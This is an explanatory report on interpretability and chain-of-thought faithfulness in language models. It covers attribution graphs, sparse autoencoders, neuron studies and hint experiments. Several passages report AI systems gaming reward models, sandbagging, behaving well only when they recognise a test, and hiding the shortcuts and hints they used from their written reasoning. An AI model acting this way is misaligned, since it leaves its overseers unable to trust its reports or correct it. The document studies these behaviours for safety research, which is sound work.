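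Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 is false, but it still justifies the answer. Anyone can check that 6 + 9 is 15 and that 3 + 5 + 1 is 9, which proves that 95 is right. A teacher deciding whether to accept the answer would learn more from Haiku's reply than from the graph. The graph is more useful for predicting when the model will go wrong, because errors in the size estimate and errors in the last digit would produce different wrong answers.

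Even a correct graph covers just one run. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe such graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), a review by researchers from five organisations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers studied many sums together and concluded that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, a structure the graphs do not reveal.

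### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The second example has an intermediate step that never appears in the text. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, Lindsey and colleagues found both an indirect path and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. In the indirect path, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for "say a capital" to produce "Austin". When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the Texas features stayed largely unchanged.

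The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Back in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than suppression alone, because damaging almost any part of a model can spoil its answer. Replacing one step and getting the matching new answer is hard to explain unless the model uses that step. When the researchers swapped in places that are not US states, some swaps worked only when they changed the features by a larger amount.

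### How often the method works

Both examples are successes that Lindsey and colleagues chose to publish. They estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to measure precisely. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. They also say that even in the successful cases, the published account captures only a small fraction of what happened in the model.

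According to the same paper, a trained researcher can sometimes spot a key mechanism within ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear after one to two hours, though testing it can take longer. Anthropic similarly reports a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words.

The failures have several causes, and more time would not fix all of them. The most important is that Ameisen and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed, so they could trace what information moved from one position to another, but not why it moved.

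For example, given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show why the model used that word rather than another. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B beside 1945 but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The team found many prompts where this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

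A graph with frozen attention probably could not explain the error in the benefits case, in which the summary gave the March balance instead of the September one. It could confirm that the figure came from the March statement, but the office could have worked that out by reading the file. The applicant wants to know why the model copied from the March statement and not the September one, which is largely a question about attention.

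Error terms cause other tracing failures. In a prompt with scrambled spelling and random capitals, the researchers asked Haiku to write software that searches for passwords, and it refused. They couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. The transcoder had probably seen little text like that in training. Typing errors, scanned forms and mixed languages in real case files could cause similar problems.

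The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's absence can be the reason for an output. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why Haiku made up an answer about someone, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The team could do this by comparing prompts about a famous name and an unknown one, but they had to know what to look for. A refused applicant who asks "Why wasn't I approved?" is also asking why something didn't happen.

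### What a 500-word answer would take

An output of 500 English words is about 670 tokens, by the usual rule of thumb. Each attribution graph explains one token, so at one to two hours per graph, tracing every token would take 670 to 1,340 hours. One trained researcher would need roughly four to eight months of full-time work, not counting any tests. If the success rate stayed at a quarter, the researcher would have satisfying accounts of about 170 of the 670 tokens.

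A sensible investigator would trace only the tokens that matter to the decision, such as a balance, a date or the word "refuse", because most tokens in a report are predictable from grammar or the previous word. Tracing ten of them would take 10 to 20 hours, plus testing, and would probably yield a satisfying explanation for two or three. That much work might be practical after a serious accident or in a large lawsuit, but not for each of the thousands of letters a benefits office sends.

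Some graphs help explain more than one word, which could reduce the work. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the final word, "rabbit", already active at the line break before the second line. When they suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". One well-chosen graph therefore revealed something about the whole line. However, they found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined.

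Long inputs, however, take more work to trace. With 235 active features per token, a prompt of 20 tokens has about 4,700 active features, and a benefits file of 3,000 tokens has about 705,000. The computation needed for a full graph rises in proportion to that number. Researchers can reduce the computation by calculating only the most influential parts, but they still have more to read. The success rate of a quarter also comes from mostly short prompts and would probably be lower on a long file where the main difficulty is finding the right passage.

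Identifying only which parts of the input influenced the answer takes less computation. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), Pan, Liu and colleagues point out that the work existing tools do for this grows with the length of the output multiplied by the length of the input. For the 670-token answer and the 3,000-token file, that is about 2 million steps. Their method, FlashTrace, analyses a whole span of output at once and runs more than 130 times faster than earlier methods. It could point the benefits office to the March statement within seconds, but it doesn't identify the features or steps between the input and the answer.

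### What has changed since March 2025

Anthropic has partly filled the gap on attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) describes a way to break down each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that receives information and one at the position that supplies it.

For "Aunt Sally", the researchers found that the relevant parts of the attention mechanism responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally" in that calculation, Haiku stopped repeating the name and suggested common names for aunts instead. On the multiple-choice question, Haiku attended to the option that carried a "correct answer" feature, and the researchers could change its choice by moving that feature to a wrong option.

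Even so, they could not fully trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs from other positions. Their method also doesn't automatically show why attention went to one place rather than another, which the benefits applicant would need to know. This problem was still open in 2026. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML that year, began from the premise that researchers lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

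Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library for the method in May, along with a page on the Neuronpedia site where anyone can generate graphs for certain open models. By August, users had made more than 7,000 graphs, according to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen. Other groups reproduced many of the original findings on open models, which makes it less likely that the results are peculiar to Anthropic's software or to Claude. But the models were small, and the behaviours found in them were often less interesting than Haiku's.

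Tracing tools now support newer models. Google DeepMind released transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, and a team at Fudan University built replacement models that include readable parts for attention as well as for neurons. Neuronpedia offers graphs of this second type for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to models that read images. Customers still cannot trace an answer from Claude or another closed model, because the tools need the model's weights.

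Each new model also needs its own transcoder, because a transcoder imitates one set of weights. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one would take about 210 hours on an H100, a common data-centre chip, for a model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Libraries such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) are meant to make this training easier to scale. A large developer can easily afford it, but a vendor that promised customers traces and updated its model every few weeks would have to repeat the training each time.

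Of the things tracing requires, the hours of human labour are the most likely to fall. In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, Nanda and Lindsey listed as open questions whether AI agents could read the graphs, group the features and run the tests, and whether the method could handle inputs of thousands of tokens. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* still relied on human experts to derive the final diagram from the graph.

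If software cut the reading time to one minute per graph, reading the graphs for all 670 tokens of the 500-word answer would take about 11 hours of machine time. Someone would then have to check 670 machine-written accounts or trust them unchecked. Faster reading also wouldn't help with prompts like the scrambled request for password-searching software, where the transcoder failed to capture most of what the model was doing.

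## Tests of whether internal explanations are correct and useful

Nobody knows the true explanation of a model's output, so researchers cannot check their accounts against it. Lindsey and colleagues had to judge which of their own graphs were satisfying, and they tested the graphs by changing features that their own tools had picked out. Other researchers have looked for checks that depend less on the judgement of whoever produced the explanation. Some compare internal tools with methods that need fewer resources on a practical task, or repeat an analysis to see whether they get the same result. Others plant a fault in a model and test whether investigators can find it.

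### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Much of this testing concerns the sparse autoencoder (SAE), for several years the most popular tool for finding features. An SAE is a network that reads a model's activations at one point and rebuilds them from a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. It is a close relative of the transcoder that Anthropic used on Haiku, except that it reproduces the same activations it reads. The reconstruction is a weighted sum:

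activations ≈ h₁ × d₁ + h₂ × d₂ + h₃ × d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations that stands for one feature, and each h is how strongly that feature is active on this input. The SAE learns the patterns without labels. Researchers, or another LLM, then name each feature after reading the text that activates it.

A linear probe is much simpler. Its maker collects labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits one weight per activation so that the weighted sum is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The probe tests only for the property its maker chose.

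In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two on detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards) and harmless ones that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The team tested the detectors on 3,850 requests from other datasets, with disguises that were not in the training examples. They expected SAEs to have the advantage because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

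Instead, the linear probe generalized better. The team scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. The best single SAE feature could not separate the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests, and further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original activations.

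The SAEs did help expose a flaw in the data, though nobody had planned to test for this. One of the best features for telling the two groups apart responded to question marks, and it could tell them apart because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team cleaned the data, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. This advantage may not be unique to SAEs, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful*, a 2025 ICML paper, reports finding similar flaws with simpler methods.

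The team gave SAE research lower priority after this. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, reports that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and uses complicated tools only when those fail. It also judges its work by success on concrete tasks. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, partly on lowering their reconstruction error, and found it hard to say what a lower error allowed anyone to do. It still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

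The winning method is seriously limited as a way to explain a particular output, because a probe can show that information is present in the activations even if the model didn't use it. Suppose a probe could detect from the benefits model's activations that the £11,200 balance was out of date. The office would know that the model had the information it needed, but still wouldn't know why the summary didn't reflect it.

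### Several explanations for one behaviour

If SAEs recovered a model's own concepts, separate training runs should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only 30% of their features. An older SAE design produced more consistent features across runs than the newer one that had become standard. Paulo and Belrose concluded that people should treat the features as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

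The earlier example of two neurons that store three concepts shows how this can happen. "Savings" was the pattern (1, 0) and "tenancy" was (−0.5, 0.87), so a sentence about both gives activations of (0.5, 0.87). One SAE could rebuild these with two active features, "savings" and "tenancy". Another could rebuild them with a single learned feature for "tenants with savings", whose pattern is (0.5, 0.87). Both reconstructions are perfect, but the training penalty on active features favours the combined version, although the network stores "savings" and "tenancy" as separate concepts.

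Readable labels are weak evidence too. Researchers often score features automatically by having an LLM describe a feature from passages in which it is active, then having an LLM predict from that description how active the feature will be in other passages. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) applied this method to networks whose weights were random numbers. Such networks have learned nothing, yet the average scores often did not distinguish them from trained ones.

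A commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a forum thread about the result, suggested that it occurs because even SAEs on random networks have features that respond to one particular token, and a description like "active on the word *balance*" is easy to write and check. If that is right, SAEs may still find real structure in trained models, but a good average score doesn't show that they do. Researchers would need to run the same analysis on a random network as a control.

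With artificial data, researchers can choose the true features in advance and count how many an SAE finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four SAE designs found only 7–9% of these features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the true features.

The same difficulty affects explanations that don't involve SAEs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed Boolean functions, which turn inputs of 0 and 1 into an output of 0 or 1. Several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour on their own, and one part could have several interpretations.

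An invented network gives the flavour. It takes two inputs, x and y, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1:

- neuron A = x + y
- neuron B = x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative
- output = A − 2 × B

With one input on, A is 1, B is 0 and the output is 1. With both on, A is 2, B is 1 and the output is 0. One researcher could say that A detects "at least one", B detects "both", and the network subtracts one from the other. Another could say that A counts the inputs that are on and B counts how many are on beyond the first. Both accounts fit all four possible inputs, but an experiment can distinguish them. Setting A to 2 while only one input is on changes the output to 2, as the counting account predicts. If A only detected "at least one", the change should have made no difference.

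Causal experiments like this are the usual answer to the charge that mechanistic explanations are just stories. But Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms could pass this kind of test on the same network, and that one algorithm could match different sets of activations inside it. The networks were tiny, and nobody can list all the candidate explanations in an LLM to measure the problem there. But an LLM has vastly more parts from which to build an explanation, so it would be surprising if the problem went away with size. In a dispute over a refused application, experts for the vendor and the applicant could perhaps each present a different account that had passed its tests.

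The applicant may not need the surviving accounts to agree on everything. If they all trace the refusal to the March balance, it makes little difference to her which one is right about the neurons. Where accounts disagree about what the model would do with a different input, someone can test them by running the model on that input. Google DeepMind recommends such tests, for example using an explanation to predict a small change to the prompt that will change the behaviour.

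Suppose one expert thinks the model copies the first balance it reads, and the other thinks it copies the largest. The March statement is both first and largest, so both explanations fit the refusal. The office can test them without access to the model's internals by putting the September statement first and running the file several times. If the summaries now give the September balance of £7,900, the largest-balance explanation is wrong.

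### Finding a fault that someone planted

Researchers usually don't know the correct explanation for a model's behavior, but they do when they have planted a fault themselves. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, even when that meant catering to the graders' supposed biases, some of them absurd. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not.

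The result is good evidence that access matters. An outside investigator who can use a model only through a vendor's website is in the same position as the losing team. The result is weaker evidence that internal tools help, because the successful teams could also search the training data and combined SAEs with other methods, including data analysis and well-chosen prompts. Four teams and one model are also too few to estimate how often an audit would succeed.

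Time is another obstacle. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that deliberately do badly on tests. The investigating team did not use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long, and the researchers still disagreed afterwards about whether SAEs would have helped. They did find features that could be taken as weak evidence of deliberate mistakes. An investigator would want to interpret such features by comparing the suspect model with the original, but the game's rules did not allow this, and features from SAEs trained on different models generally don't correspond.

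Comparing a modified model with the original can work well when the original is available. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a modified open model with the same neuron in the unmodified version. This helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had trained into the model. They also used single neurons to detect harmful text, but these usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE features had at Google DeepMind.

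Internal tools have also helped with a fault that nobody planted. Google DeepMind reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this much simpler method. Subtracting a pattern can have side effects, so it is hard to be certain that the model misbehaved only because it no longer recognised the test.

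The people in that episode could not fully explain why the model behaved as it did, but they knew enough about one pattern to repair a test. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, and that it now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of its priorities is finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, which is closer to what a refused applicant wants than a complete map of the network. Another is monitoring for problems that models don't mention in their written reasoning.

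### Putting activations into words

Researchers have also trained LLMs to interpret other models' activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In one demonstration, the model under study had learned to play Taboo, where it had to get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle, given only activations and a question, identified both the game and the word.

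An official could ask such a tool "Why did the summary give £11,200?" and get a readable reply in seconds, but it would be hard to know where the reply came from. Oracles are usually trained partly to predict the text just before or after the activations they receive, so they get good at reconstructing text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can work out the surrounding text and then answer from that text alone. In the benefits case, it might correctly reply that the model relied on the March statement, but anyone who had read the file could have said the same.

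Secret-word games are a better check because the answer never appears in the conversation. But an oracle that reconstructed the hints could still guess "tree", as a human player would. A sensible control is to give the same questions to an ordinary LLM that sees only the text. If that LLM does as well as the oracle, the oracle's answers are not evidence about the model's internals.

The 2026 work improved the oracles with better training conversations and with activations from several layers and positions at once. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better basic training task, which has not yet been found. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum critique, makes a broader complaint about NLAs, which are related tools that write descriptions of activations. It argues that nobody can trace which part of the activations led to a description, and that the tool can hallucinate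 the thoughts it is supposed to report. The official would then have two unexplained outputs instead of one. DARPA had the same worry about automated explanations.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses a fixed calculation to turn a model's activations into the concepts they represent, rather than a second model that could make up a plausible story. A Jacobian is a table of how much each later number in a calculation changes when each earlier number changes slightly. Anthropic's researchers average these tables over many positions in text to get one fixed calculation per layer. Some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described a version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version was more reliable at showing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, similar to "Texas"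 in the question about Dallas. Because the calculation is still an average over many texts, it can be wrong about the one file in dispute.

### The dispute over single neurons

SAEs and transcoders became popular because many neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts. Anthropic concluded in 2023 that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon.

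In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks that what looked like arbitrary mixing is mostly neurons expanding into related jobs. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself". Because that phrase doesn't contain "iy", the neuron might well seem arbitrary to someone who saw only its final state.

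The 90% is a rough figure from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges how much it depends on judgement. It changes with how many weak activations the researcher includes and what counts as "one thing". Cammarata also works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability. The companion paper provides more useful evidence because it tests whether descriptions of neurons lead to correct predictions.

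Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents describe neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model could tell from a description, with 95% accuracy, whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the non-activating passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than a near miss. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and substituted activations that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair, but only for strong activations. The team also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection, which would be difficult if the descriptions were wrong.

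Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's computation as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for both a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the Gospels (John as the author of the fourth). Judged only by what activates it, the neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

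This result could hold even if Cammarata's 90% is far too high. A neuron might do several unrelated jobs at different times but only one at any moment, and explaining one output requires knowing only what the neuron was doing at that moment. Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually keeps getting a fact right until someone alters many neurons. Most of those neurons represent something related to the fact, so an explanation may be readable but long.

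Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), applies the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and focuses on how long the resulting explanations would be. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% from the smallest model to the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one label per second, a person would need 79 hours to read the neuron labels for a single token in the largest model.

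Most of those neurons probably have little to do with any particular decision, since the 2.9% limit covers everything the model predicts, including grammar and punctuation. Arora and colleagues found that neurons give as compact a description as SAE features, and traced which neurons affected an output. Because neurons are parts of the model itself, tracing through them would avoid two problems with attribution graphs: there would be no imperfect copy to correct with error terms, and a vendor would not have to train a new transcoder for every update. The vendor would still have to recheck its descriptions of the neurons, but might not have to rewrite them all, because Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning tends to reuse the neurons' existing functions.

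All of these results come from open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques work on those labs' unpublished designs, though some of the work probably carries over.

Even perfectly labelled neurons might not explain why the benefits model used the March statement instead of the September one, because that choice probably happened in the attention calculation, which none of these neuron studies was designed to label.

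## Asking the model why it answered as it did

An official who wants to know why the benefits model recommended refusal can ask it, but the reply can be wrong, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added two numbers. Researchers have tried to measure how often such explanations are wrong, and the rate depends partly on whether the model wrote its reasons before or after its answer.

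### Before the answer and after it

Each token depends only on what came earlier, so an explanation written after an answer can't have caused it. When the official types "Why did you recommend refusal?", the model continues a conversation that already contains the recommendation. Attention gives it access to activations from the earlier text, so an accurate reply is possible. But developers can't easily train a model to give accurate replies, because they usually don't know the true reasons either.

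A chain of thought, the working a model writes before its final answer, is a better candidate for an explanation. Suppose the model writes "The latest statement shows £7,900, which is under the limit" before making its recommendation. That sentence becomes part of the input and makes "approve" more likely. Developers train "reasoning" models to write such working at length.

A model's working doesn't always affect its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut off Claude models' working early or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever the working contains, the working probably had little effect on it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a later study of the same problem, reports that the effect of these changes varied substantially from task to task.

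Many researchers treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to make models interpretable. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

### The hint experiment

Researchers can supply a reason themselves, much as they plant faults for auditors to find, and check whether the model mentions it. The standard experiment has four steps:

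1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, say B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to B.
4. Count how often the chain of thought in those cases mentions the hint.

If a model answers C without a hint and B with it, the hint probably made the difference. If the model's written reasoning argues for B on its merits and never mentions the hint, it leaves out the deciding factor.

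Turpin and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased their prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an expert, and found that models followed the bias without mentioning it. Part of the prompt affected the answer without going through the written reasoning. The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result counts against a simple picture in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning alone leads to the answer.

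Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) then tested whether reasoning models mention the hints they use, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases in which it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The written reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint, so a long explanation can still omit something that influenced the answer.

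Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions, always hinting at a wrong answer. When the hint was in words, the models switched to the hinted answer about a third of the time, which gave 10,276 cases. Young scored these cases in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the working depended on the hint. The second method searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor said", then sent only unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

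| What the hint told the model | Faithful, according to Claude | Faithful, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

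Results for the professor hint depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging it. The phrase search counted any mention of the professor's view, so almost every case passed. Claude passed a case only if the working relied on that view to reach the answer, and only about half the cases did. A model could mention the professor's view, set it aside and then write an apparently independent argument for the same answer. The reader would know about the hint but not that it had determined the answer.

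Chance also affects these rates, because models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. Suppose that with a hint towards B, a model switches from C to B in 24% of runs and to A or D in another 8%. If random switches are spread evenly across the other options, the model switches to B by chance in about 4% of runs and because of the hint in the remaining 20%. If the working mentions the hint in half of the switches to B, or 12% of runs, the corrected rate is 12 out of 20, or 60% rather than 50%. Chen and colleagues made a correction of this kind. Young counted every switch to the hinted answer, which probably makes the models look somewhat less faithful than they are.

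The benefits office could run the same kind of check on its own model. If deleting the note about the missed appointment changes the approval rate, the note should appear among the model's stated reasons. But this check only covers factors that someone already suspects.

### What newer models do

Anthropic wrote in the system cards for several Claude 4 models that tests like these were no longer informative, because the models had mostly stopped using hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this, based on a replication on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and several Gemini models. An automated system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the experiments, which a person had mostly designed. Every model still followed some hints. The newer Claude models followed them less than the older ones in Chen's study, but much more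 than "essentially not at all", the description in one system card.

All thirty models acknowledged following a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap was an artefact. The researchers could test a correct hint only on a question the model had first got wrong, and models sometimes get such a question right on a second attempt without help. Removing the questions that a model ever solved by itself cut the gap to 19 points.

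The remaining difference may arise because a model given a correct hint can often write a sound argument for the answer without mentioning the hint, whereas a false answer is harder to support without appealing to it. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This is mildly reassuring for anyone looking for the cause of an error, since models seem more likely to mention the influences that led them astray.

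The same replication could not reproduce Chen's figures for DeepSeek-R1. It found a faithfulness rate far above Chen's 39%, as did Young, who measured 74.8% using a Claude judge. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, which may explain some of that difference. But the replication used Chen's wording, so the choice of judge probably matters too. On the same transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 gave R1's working a much higher faithfulness rating than the older Claude 3 Opus did, and the older judge's rating was close to Chen's.

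One case shows why judges disagree about whether an explanation is faithful. DeepSeek-R1 was asked whether a buyer could enforce an oral price of $100,000 against a written contract for $110,000. Its response went through the law, gave the answer hinted at in the metadata, and added that the metadata confirmed it. Claude 3 Opus rated this faithful because the response mentioned the hint and used it. Claude Opus 4.8 did not, because the legal argument seemed sufficient without the hint. A lawyer who read only the transcript could reasonably agree with either judge.

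There is no single rate at which even one model gives its real reasons, but every study finds omissions. In Young's results, the best of the 12 models still left out the hint's role in about one case in ten, and an official reading one explanation can't tell whether it is one of those cases. A high score also doesn't mean that the rest of the model's working is true, because the experiment checks only one planted factor.

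Models' explanations can also be unfaithful without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether one thing is larger than another, and "yes" again when asked whether it is smaller, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

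*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some chains of thought that seem unfaithful are only incomplete. They may leave out one influence while describing others correctly, as a good summary might. That is a fair defence of chain of thought in general, but it doesn't help an applicant if the missing influence is the one that decided her case.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

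Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. A model in training sometimes finds a shortcut, such as code that passes the tests without doing the job, and developers penalise this when they catch it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a Google training run in which such a penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

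Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the training run by what the model wrote about shortcuts would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

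The penalty was probably the cause, because in a similar run where it no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. At the end of the affected run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. That run was small and not part of any released model's training, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A vendor whose customers complain about untidy or alarming reasoning faces the same risk. It could train the model to write more presentable reasoning, which might satisfy the customers but reveal less about how the model reached its answers.

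Factors other than penalties can also keep models from mentioning the hints they use. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

### When the working has to be on the page

The usual hints are very easy to use. A model can read "the answer is A" and answer A without writing anything down, so there's little reason for the hint to appear in its chain of thought. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that chain of thought is much more reliable when a model needs it to get the answer.

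METR gave three models maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. Some clues took work to decode. For example, one gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase, so the model had to count the 54 characters to get 4,056. METR also checked which clues each model could decode without written working. In 21,272 runs with clues that required working, METR found only three in which the model plausibly hid both its steps and its use of the clue.

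That result depends on a lenient definition. METR counted a model's working as faithful if the model either disclosed that it used the clue or showed every major step. In METR's illustration, a model attributes the sum 7 + 8 × 2 to a dream, works it out correctly and still counts as faithful. Models were not reliably faithful on the stricter test of whether the working mentioned the clue, even when the clues were complex. An engineer who wants to follow a calculation might accept the lenient definition, but the benefits applicant would not, because she needs to know which document the figure came from.

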